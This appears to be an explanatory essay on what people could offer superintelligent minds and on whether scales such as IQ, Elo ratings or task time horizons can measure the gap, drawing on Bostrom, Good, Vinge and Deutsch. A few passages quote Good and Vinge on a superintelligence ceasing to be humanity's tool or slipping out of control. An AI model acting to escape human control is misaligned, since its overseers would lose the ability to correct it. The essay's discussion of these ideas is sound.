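# What people could offer far more intelligent minds, and what a gap in intellect would do to human standing

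## The question and the ideas it depends on

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field of thought. Writers on computing have asked since the middle of the twentieth century what would become of people who had to live beside one. If another mind can do everything you can do, better and more cheaply, what do you still add, and how will that mind and other people treat you?

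A bookkeeper who loses work to accounting software faces a mild version of this problem. The bookkeeper can move to work the software does badly, such as calming an angry client, and keeps a vote and friends whatever happens to the job. A superintelligence would calm the client better than the bookkeeper could. That leaves the vote and the friends, and it is not obvious how much either depends on the bookkeeper being useful.

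### Superintelligence and its forms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom includes scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills among those fields. A machine that could prove theorems but not comfort anyone would leave people an obvious job, but it would not meet this definition. A superintelligence could run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a conversation in real time.

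In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* Bostrom divided the idea into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, sets out.

- **Speed.** The mind does what a human mind does, only faster. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the jailers. For that prisoner, a ten-second pause in the conversation would last nearly four months.
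- **Collective.** Many smaller intellects together far outperform any existing one, especially on work that splits into parts. A million copies of one excellent engineer, sharing their memories, would be an example. Corporations come nearest today, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, but Bostrom kept the term for something much more powerful than any human group so far.
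- **Quality.** The mind has thoughts that people cannot in practice have, at whatever speed. The usual comparison is between people and other animals. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

What people could add depends a good deal on the form of superintelligence. A patient person could in principle follow anything a speed superintelligence thought, so the main drawback of working with people would be their slowness. People might be no more able to follow a quality superintelligence's thinking than a dog is to follow ours. The distinction may not last, though, since Bostrom expected that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others.

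Some researchers doubted that such a mind would appear in the way Bostrom feared, or at all. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, collected several of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so no single project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested that growing complexity might limit intelligence to around the human level. Machines would then be about as clever as people but have much quicker access to knowledge, which people might also gain. If Bengio is right, most of this subject reduces to a question about speed and memory. Measuring the distance between two minds is a separate problem ("Whether any scale can measure the gap").

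### What a person might contribute

From here on, a "contribution" means anything a person adds that the other mind would otherwise lack, or would have to give up something else to get. A person can therefore do a job worse than the machine would and still contribute, if doing the job itself would require the machine to make that sacrifice.

The most familiar contribution is useful output, such as a translation, a diagnosis or a repaired roof. The recipient cares about its quality and price but need not care who made it, so the producer can be replaced as soon as a better or cheaper one appears.

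Other things are valuable only because a person does them. An apology has to come from whoever did the wrong, so a machine cannot supply it, however well it words one. Some contests work the same way. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder compares mathematicians with the professional players of the board game Go whom the program AlphaGo overtook. The players can go on competing, because Go is a contest between people. Mathematics is cumulative, and once anyone or anything has proved a theorem, it stays proved. Being overtaken is therefore a greater loss for a mathematician than for a Go player, because more of the value of a mathematician's work lies in its results.

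People also decide what the work is for. Somebody has to choose which disease to study first, or whether a town should build a bridge. A more intelligent mind might predict the results of each choice far better than the townspeople, but it would still need to know what they want, and their wanting the bridge is part of what makes it worth building. This contribution seems less likely to be replaced than people's output, though a mind that knew the townspeople well enough might guess their answer before they had worked it out.

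### Social standing

Social standing is a person's place among others, and it consists of moral status, political authority and esteem. Moral status is how much a being's interests and rights count for its own sake. Most people think a newborn baby has full moral status, even though it can't produce anything or make decisions. Political authority is the right to a say in decisions that bind everyone, and in a democracy more intelligent voters have no more of it than others. Esteem is the admiration and deference that others give freely. It depends on ability much more than the other two do, and nobody can claim it as a right.

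In ordinary life, people can have one of these kinds of standing without another, and the same could be true of humans living alongside a superintelligence. They might lose the world's admiration but keep their votes. Vinge thought the best that unaltered humans could hope for was kind treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". In that world their interests would still count, but they would only seem to have authority.

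Vinge also passed on a suggestion by the engineer Eric Drexler that, given what advanced technology could do, governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. Rulers may respect people's rights partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If so, people who were no longer useful could lose their political authority even though no one had shown that they deserved to lose it.

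### Turing, Good and Vinge

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid much of the groundwork for computing, defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains" in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. His argument rests on universality, the ability of a digital computer to imitate any other calculating machine. If any machine deserves to be called a brain, so does a suitably programmed digital computer. No recording of the talk survives, but the script does. According to The Aperiodical's *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts* (2018), Turing saw no limit to what computers might achieve and expected programming to become more like teaching. Nothing in the argument from universality implies that machines would stop at the human level.

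In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition later writers often omit.

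Good also valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who by one estimate had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He added "although the sign is uncertain", since the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. Until such a machine arrived, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He then weakened the case for the human contribution by observing that much of what passes for imagination in chess is routine to a master, and that a machine could perform routine.

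Vinge thought that Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and before then he expected truly productive work to belong to a smaller and smaller elite. He could offer little on how the people left behind should be treated beyond a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered as Good's: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge found the idea wonderful but admitted that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it.

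### What AI had done by December 2026

In mathematics the question stopped being hypothetical in 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts how many problems on Wikipedia's list of famous open problems were solved each year. It finds about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI, including three announced solutions not yet on the list. In May a model from OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can in some cases "blow up"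 into infinite values. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain hard problems. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude models. Also in November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger version of the Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. On 24 November OpenAI announced a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, a measure of how hard it is to multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4, a value that had been an open question since 1969.

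The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives a version that needs little background. Suppose each whole number *x* above 1 had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. The hypothesis is that the true count of primes up to *n* differs from the count we would then expect by at most about the square root of *n*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

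Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Leonardo de Moura, a Brazilian computer scientist, released it in 2013. The writer of a Lean proof first states the theorem, with every term exactly defined, and then builds the argument in steps. A program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step by fixed logical rules, so nobody has to follow the argument in order to know that it holds. People do have to make sure that the theorem in the file is the one they meant. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

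1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

Using several checkers guards against faults in any one of them. Aaronson recalls that bugs in Lean's kernel have let through proofs that 0 = 1. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which show all 175,187 modules of the proof compiling without error. Sutherland ran those checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so machines did much of the checking too.

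People still had a part in these results. Pagel describes AI systems that propose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims and try many of them at once, with some agents supervising others, while the human mathematician frames the question and steers. This most resembles the collective form of Bostrom's three, though it is hard to tell from outside how much of the success also came from better thinking. djbinder writes that the systems are now superhuman at solving open problems, but mathematics is one field, and Bostrom's definition requires superhuman ability in practically all of them. Good's intelligence explosion would require AI to take over AI research in particular, and Aaronson reports that many of the smartest people he knows expect such self-improvement within 12 to 18 months.

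### Enhanced people and extraterrestrials

The more intelligent mind could be an enhanced human, perhaps a neighbour or a grandchild, rather than a computer. Two of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed enhance people, either by connecting them so closely to computers that they count as superhuman or by improving their brains biologically. Vinge hoped at first that this would be safer, until a reviewer of his draft pointed out that it "creates a rather sinister elite". He came to suspect that a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human who still had the instincts of a species that evolved through deadly competition.

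Extraterrestrials raise the question too, and people had thought about that case before Vinge wrote. When he looked for the source of Good's Meta-Golden Rule, he could not find it, but he did find work by G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley on "metalaw", the rules that might govern dealings between humans and beings from other worlds. Such beings would arrive knowing nothing of human languages or history, so people could at least tell them things, but an AI system that has already absorbed a vast body of what people have published has less to learn by asking.

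## Whether any scale can measure the gap

People often use numbers to describe the intelligence gap, imagining an AI ten times as clever as Einstein or one with an IQ of 1,000. Whether these phrases mean anything depends on the kind of scale behind them. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what you can sensibly do with their numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner-up may be a tenth of a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is arbitrary. So 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the ratio changes when you convert both to Fahrenheit (68 and 50). A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a rock that is twice as heavy as another in kilograms is also twice as heavy in pounds.

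"More intelligent" needs only an ordinal scale, "40 points more intelligent" needs an interval scale, and "twice as intelligent" needs a ratio scale. Having to invent the unit is no objection to such a scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that the metre began as an agreed fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator.

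### IQ

An IQ score is a rank among people of the same age. Test makers give the test to a sample, put the raw scores in order and assign numbers so that the results follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 740 scores 145 or more. The samples usually contain a few thousand people, so only a handful of them score that high, and higher scores depend more and more on the assumed shape of the curve.

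IQ scores rank people on a normal curve, and the highest scorer alive would have an IQ of about 195. That is 6.33 standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in eight billion would reach. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, a rank too rare for anyone to observe. The odds of reaching it would be roughly one in 10^784, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

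Doubling an IQ doesn't mean anything either, because an IQ of zero is not an absence of intelligence. Had test makers chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, "twice the average" would mean five standard deviations above the mean instead of nearly seven, as it does now. The earliest IQ scores did allow doubling. They were calculated by dividing a child's mental age by their real age and multiplying by 100, so a five-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old scored 200. This method fails for adults, because nobody expects a typical 60-year-old to solve puzzles twice as well as a typical 30-year-old.

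In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, and remarked that we would still have no idea what it could do, since it might have only a set of special methods for answering IQ questions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a similar point about existing systems. Skill at such puzzles may go along with wider ability in people, but even if it does, that is a fact only about humans. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but we can infer little from those scores alone about what else the models can do.

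### Chess ratings

Chess players measure gaps by playing each other. In the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher can expect this share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

If the gap is 800 points, the weaker player gets 1/(1 + 10²), or about 1%, of the points. The gap between the best human and the best program is roughly that size. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2,882 in 2014 and has more recently been rated around 2,840, while computer rating lists put the program Stockfish somewhat above 3,600. This estimate of the gap is rough, because programs' ratings come from games against other programs, and grandmasters hardly ever play them in rated games.

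Elo is an interval scale. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. "Twice as good" could instead be defined as scoring two points for every one the opponent scores. A lead of 120 points anywhere on the scale would then make a player twice as good, and Stockfish's 800-point lead over Carlsen would make it a hundred times as good.

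This is the clearest meaning anyone has given to "twice as good" at a mental skill, but it applies only to chess. Chess may also be too limited to show a very large gap. Most experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and if they are right, even a perfect player could not get far ahead of an opponent who almost never loses. A mind that understood chess vastly better than Stockfish might therefore be unable to show it in its results.

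### Formulas meant to cover every mind

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure for any agent in any surroundings:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
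- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

Nobody can compute the result, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter program does, including those that run for ever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify the ones that do. Legg and Joel Veness have approximated the measure by testing agents on randomly chosen programs. K also depends on the choice of programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this choice can change the results so much that they called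 the measure entirely subjective.

The formula does have a true zero, the score of an agent that never earns any reward, so it makes sense to say that one score is twice another. But the total cannot exceed 1, so no agent can be twice as intelligent as one that scores 0.6. The weights also favour very simple worlds. A setting as complicated as a hospital or a parliament would take so many bits to describe that it would add almost nothing to the score, so two minds could perform very differently there and still score nearly the same.

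Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, doubts that ordinary numbers are suited to measuring intelligence. On such a scale, if each agent in an endless series scores at least one point more than the one before, the series must eventually overtake any other agent. Alexander sees no reason why this must hold for minds. A master designer could spend eternity building better and better agents, all less intelligent than itself. If so, people might keep improving by real steps forever and never catch up with a far more intelligent mind ("Whether enhanced people would close the gap").

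Alexander therefore uses ordinals, numbers that continue past the infinite series 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first ordinal after these is ω, followed by ω + 1. You reach ω by noticing the pattern in the series instead of counting through it, and later jumps require you to notice patterns among patterns. An agent's level is the limit of the ordinals it can recognise from their descriptions. Doubling becomes ambiguous, because multiplying ω by 2 gives either a larger ordinal or ω again, depending on the order of multiplication.

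Alexander also proves that an agent that knows another agent's program, and knows that the other agent is truthful, must have the higher level of the two. Alexander takes this as evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, since it seems to imply that designers cannot build anything above their own level. But the agents in the proof are highly idealised: they never act, and they know everything that follows logically from what they know. Real engineers routinely build AI systems without knowing that everything the systems assert is true, so the theorem does not rule out such systems surpassing their makers.

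Robert Freitas's Sentience Quotient, described in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in 1984, measures hardware instead. It is the base-10 logarithm of the number of bits a mind processes per second for each kilogram of its mass. Freitas put humans at about +13, the Cray-1 supercomputer at +9, plants at about −2 and the physical limit near +50. Each extra point means ten times as much processing per kilogram, so doubling the processing adds only 0.3. The quotient doesn't measure what the processing achieves or how much of it there is in total, so a data centre gets the same score as one of its chips. A modern AI chip weighs a kilogram or two and does around 10^15 operations a second, which puts it above the human brain whatever software it is running.

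### Scales built from the difficulty of tasks

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues began by grading tasks instead of minds. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing what a task demands at levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. To pass the Sally–Anne test, for example, you have to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although Anne has since moved it. The test might rate level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

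A language model used the rubrics to annotate 16,108 test questions with demand levels, which gave the method its name, ADeLe (annotated demand levels). An AI system's profile lists the level it can usually manage for each of 18 abilities, without combining them into a total. If a system's abilities on four of the scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the system manages only level 2.

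Nothing in the rubrics guarantees that level 3 for attention is as hard to reach as level 3 for knowledge. Romero and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original scales, tried to make them comparable by tying every level to the share of the world's population that could succeed:

L = −log_B(*p*)

Here *p* is the chance that a randomly chosen living person would get the answer right, and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can do is at level 1, and one that a thousandth can do is at level 3. A task that only one person in eight billion can do is at level 9.9, the highest level any living person could reach. Nobody alive could do a task at level 12 or level 15, so counting how many people succeed could not show which is harder.

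Romero and colleagues estimated the base for each dimension, and few of the estimates were near 10. If the estimates held all the way up the scale, the most able person alive would be at very different levels on different rubrics.

| Dimension | Estimated base | Level that one person in eight billion would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of material | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8.0 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 12.0 |
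| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14.0 |

The base for comprehension came out close to 1. People's success hardly fell as the rubric's levels rose, so those levels are a poor measure of how hard the tasks are for people.

These estimates are shaky. The human results came from sources such as school tests and short reasoning tests, and the researchers then used language models to estimate how the whole world would have done. To check such estimates, they had models predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's. On one set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and tracked the true results less closely than the subgroup's unadjusted scores did. There were also few very hard questions, which matter most for a superintelligence.

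Romero and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale, with zero at the point where everybody succeeds, so doubling a level squares the rarity. Going from level 2 to level 4 means going from one person in a hundred to one in ten thousand, and going from level 3 to level 6 means going from one in a thousand to one in a million. "Twice" therefore has an exact meaning, but it describes how rare an ability is among people, as IQ does.

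### How long a task would take a person

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate this time for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve showing how an AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the AI can do, though the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

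The horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026). METR's newest measurements, from 20 November, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

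Time has a true zero, so one AI time horizon can be twice another, but it is less clear that an AI with twice the horizon is twice as able. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. So a system can go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

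The individual figures are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a consistent error in the human times could plausibly raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, so the trend is much better established than any single score.

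Choosing other kinds of task changes the scores much more. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam analyzed figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

Like IQ, even a perfect version of this scale would run out of people to compare against. If a task length of one working week doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a 40-year career in a little over three years. After that, no one person could finish the tasks, and METR would have to estimate how long teams or generations would need. Some tasks are already past that point. For example, nobody knows how long people would have needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI.

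### One line or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any attempt to rank minds on a single line is bound to fail. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list them or decide how much each should count. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about as plausible will give it a very different score.

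They also object to using people as the standard. People learn languages easily but have tiny working memories and find abstract logic hard, and another species would not have chosen our strengths as the test of general intelligence. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but this doesn't show a general lack of intelligence any more than optical illusions do in people.

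Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 ranks as "more intelligent" depends on how much weight programming gets. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on this index and Fable scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A single score can also hide uneven performance within one field. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

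A single number measures human intelligence better than Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so one score carries a good deal of information about the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who stressed how separate human abilities are, but most specialists in testing disagree with him. The pair's argument against a single scale is stronger for machines, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in an AI.

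Their opponents can accept almost all of this. Suppose a machine scores 9 and 7 on two abilities and a person scores 5 and 6. The machine has the higher weighted average whatever the weights, so it ranks first even if no one set of weights is correct. The size of its lead depends on the weights and could be anything from 1 point to 4. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence relies on this sort of comparison, since it requires a lead in practically every field rather than a high total.

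One mind may also be far ahead of another overall even if it does worse at a few tasks. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that it isn't. It adds that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. In a well-known 2007 experiment, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at remembering numerals that flashed briefly on a screen, but people still keep chimpanzees in zoos.

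So the disagreement that matters for human contributions is about which exceptions will remain and whether they will be worth anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. People still have some today. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its research and judged none of the results good enough to use.

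Some of these advantages are shrinking. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". Machines are built differently from us, which is a good reason to expect their pattern of strengths to differ from ours, but a weaker reason to expect their worst abilities to stay below our best. A machine could have a different pattern of strengths and still surpass us in every ability.

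In *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017), Hernandez-Orallo, who later worked on ADeLe, also holds that intelligence has no gold standard, but still wants better instruments. Hernandez-Orallo worries more about how unequally intelligence is distributed than about how much of it there is. A profile of abilities is more useful for that concern than a total score, because it shows which abilities people could still offer.

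### The village idiot and Einstein

In the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that people wrongly picture the scale of intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein. He thought the two would be at almost the same point on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, because all humans have brains of essentially the same design. He expected an AI climbing that scale to look unimpressive for a long time and then go from village idiot to Einstein very quickly.

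Saying that the village idiot and Einstein are "close together" is a claim about distance, so it requires at least an interval scale, and the available scales give different results. Freitas's quotient puts both at +13, but it also puts the chimpanzee at or very near that score. IQ and the calibrated ADeLe levels necessarily put the two men far apart, because their units are based on differences between people. In chess, about 1,800 points separate Carlsen from a novice rated 1,000 and only about 800 separate him from Stockfish, so the human range is more than twice as wide as the gap above it.

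Yudkowsky's prediction about speed can be tested without settling any of this, by looking at how long AI has taken to get from ordinary human performance to the best. In chess it took about thirty years. Mac Hack played like a modest club player in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Mathematics went much faster. In 2021 a version of GPT-3 trained for the purpose solved only about a third of a set of primary-school word problems, and five years later Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky's picture fits mathematics far better than chess, but spending on AI also rose enormously in those five years, so some of the speed must come from that rather than from any narrowness in the human range.

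## Whether people could understand what such minds produce

A mathematician who can't follow a proof can't extend it, simplify it or see where else its ideas might work. What people could add to a superintelligence's work therefore depends partly on whether they could understand it. Given time and help, they could if the superintelligence differed from them only in degree, for example by thinking faster, but perhaps not if it differed in kind.

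### Deutsch's argument for a difference of degree

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes that people can in principle understand anything any other mind can. He gave Patel a four-premise argument for this in *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast.

1. A brain can run any program that a computer can run, within the limits of its speed and memory. This is Turing's universality, applied to people.
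2. People can add speed and memory. Pencil and paper already do some of this, and if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. No special hardware could give another mind ideas that ours can't have. If one part of a brain produces mathematical insight, it does so by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the other parts. An artificial device could compute those signals and do the same job.
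4. People are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion, quotes at length, Deutsch argues that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than a myth about gods.

If all four hold, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than we do, but it would have no thoughts that we could not understand.

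Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with computers. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that an old laptop and a supercomputer are both universal machines but are obviously not equally capable. Deutsch can accept this, since he excludes speed and memory from the start and claims only that the range of possible thoughts is the same. Still, the objection makes his conclusion less reassuring to someone hoping to be useful, because a colleague who needs a thousand years to reach the same thought would contribute little.

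The move from running a program to understanding something is harder to defend. One contributor to the online discussion says that, with an endless notebook and endless time, they could probably work out a very large value of the Ackermann function, which produces huge numbers from small ones, and still not understand the result. Another replies that Deutsch never treated computing and explaining as the same ability. That seems right, but it means that the universality of brains as computers no longer supports the fourth premise, which then rests mainly on the comparison with myths.

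Patel doubted that the premise held even among humans. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey and cannot, for example, total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch answered that so large a group could not all have defective brains, so they must lack the background knowledge or the wish to acquire it. He compared them to an acquaintance who would love to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, which is hard to explain if differences between people come from culture and choice. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share, which is possible, but he had no candidate for it.

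### Cognitive closure and the chimpanzee

In a 1989 paper on consciousness, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and McGinn saw no reason to think that humans had no such limits. His example was the link between the brain and consciousness. We are acquainted with consciousness only through introspection and with the brain only through the senses, and McGinn argued that neither could supply a concept of what connects them.

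He also insisted that the connection was perfectly natural and that some other kind of mind might find it easy to understand. This is a good reply to Deutsch's charge of myth-making, since something can be beyond a mind's understanding without being supernatural, as quantum theory is for chimpanzees.

The astronomer Martin Rees made the same point about humans by comparing us to chimpanzees, which cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch thinks the comparison fails because humans have crossed a threshold that other apes have not. But he also told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. This preserves his principle but weakens it. Nobody would describe rewiring an ape's brain as teaching it physics, and a person who needed similar treatment to follow a superintelligence would be in much the same position as the ape. A contributor to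 the online discussion expects that a gradually enhanced version of themselves could come to understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it to the present one, just as an adult could not explain to a child in kindergarten what group theory means for semiconductors.

The evidence for closure is thin, though. Chimpanzees have no writing and nothing like human language, so they can't ask questions or record an unfinished argument and return to it later. Acquiring those tools may be a step that a species takes only once. People haven't yet solved the problem McGinn uses as his example, but that doesn't show that they can't. Until recently it was hard to see what better evidence could look like, since nobody can point to an idea they are unable to have. Machines now make it possible to look for such evidence, because they can produce correct results that nobody yet understands.

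### An explanation longer than a lifetime

Suppose a superintelligence offers an explanation in which every step is easy, but which takes 200 years to read, so nobody would live to finish it. For Deutsch, the only obstacles are speed and memory. McGinn's cognitive closure doesn't apply either, because the reader has all the concepts needed. Under both theories, the explanation is therefore still humanly understandable.

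Logic guarantees that some theorems have shortest proofs enormously longer than the theorems themselves. Otherwise, a rule could compute a maximum length for any statement's shortest proof, if it had one, and checking every possible proof up to that length would show whether the statement was provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Stronger axioms can shorten particular proofs, but the same argument then applies to the stronger system. This argument doesn't establish whether any of these theorems would interest anyone.

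People have dealt with very long proofs by dividing the work. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 journal pages. Specialists understood their own parts and trusted one another for the rest. Such understanding belongs more to the community than to any one member, and it is possible only if the proof divides into parts that a person can work through.

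### Shortening the Riemann proof

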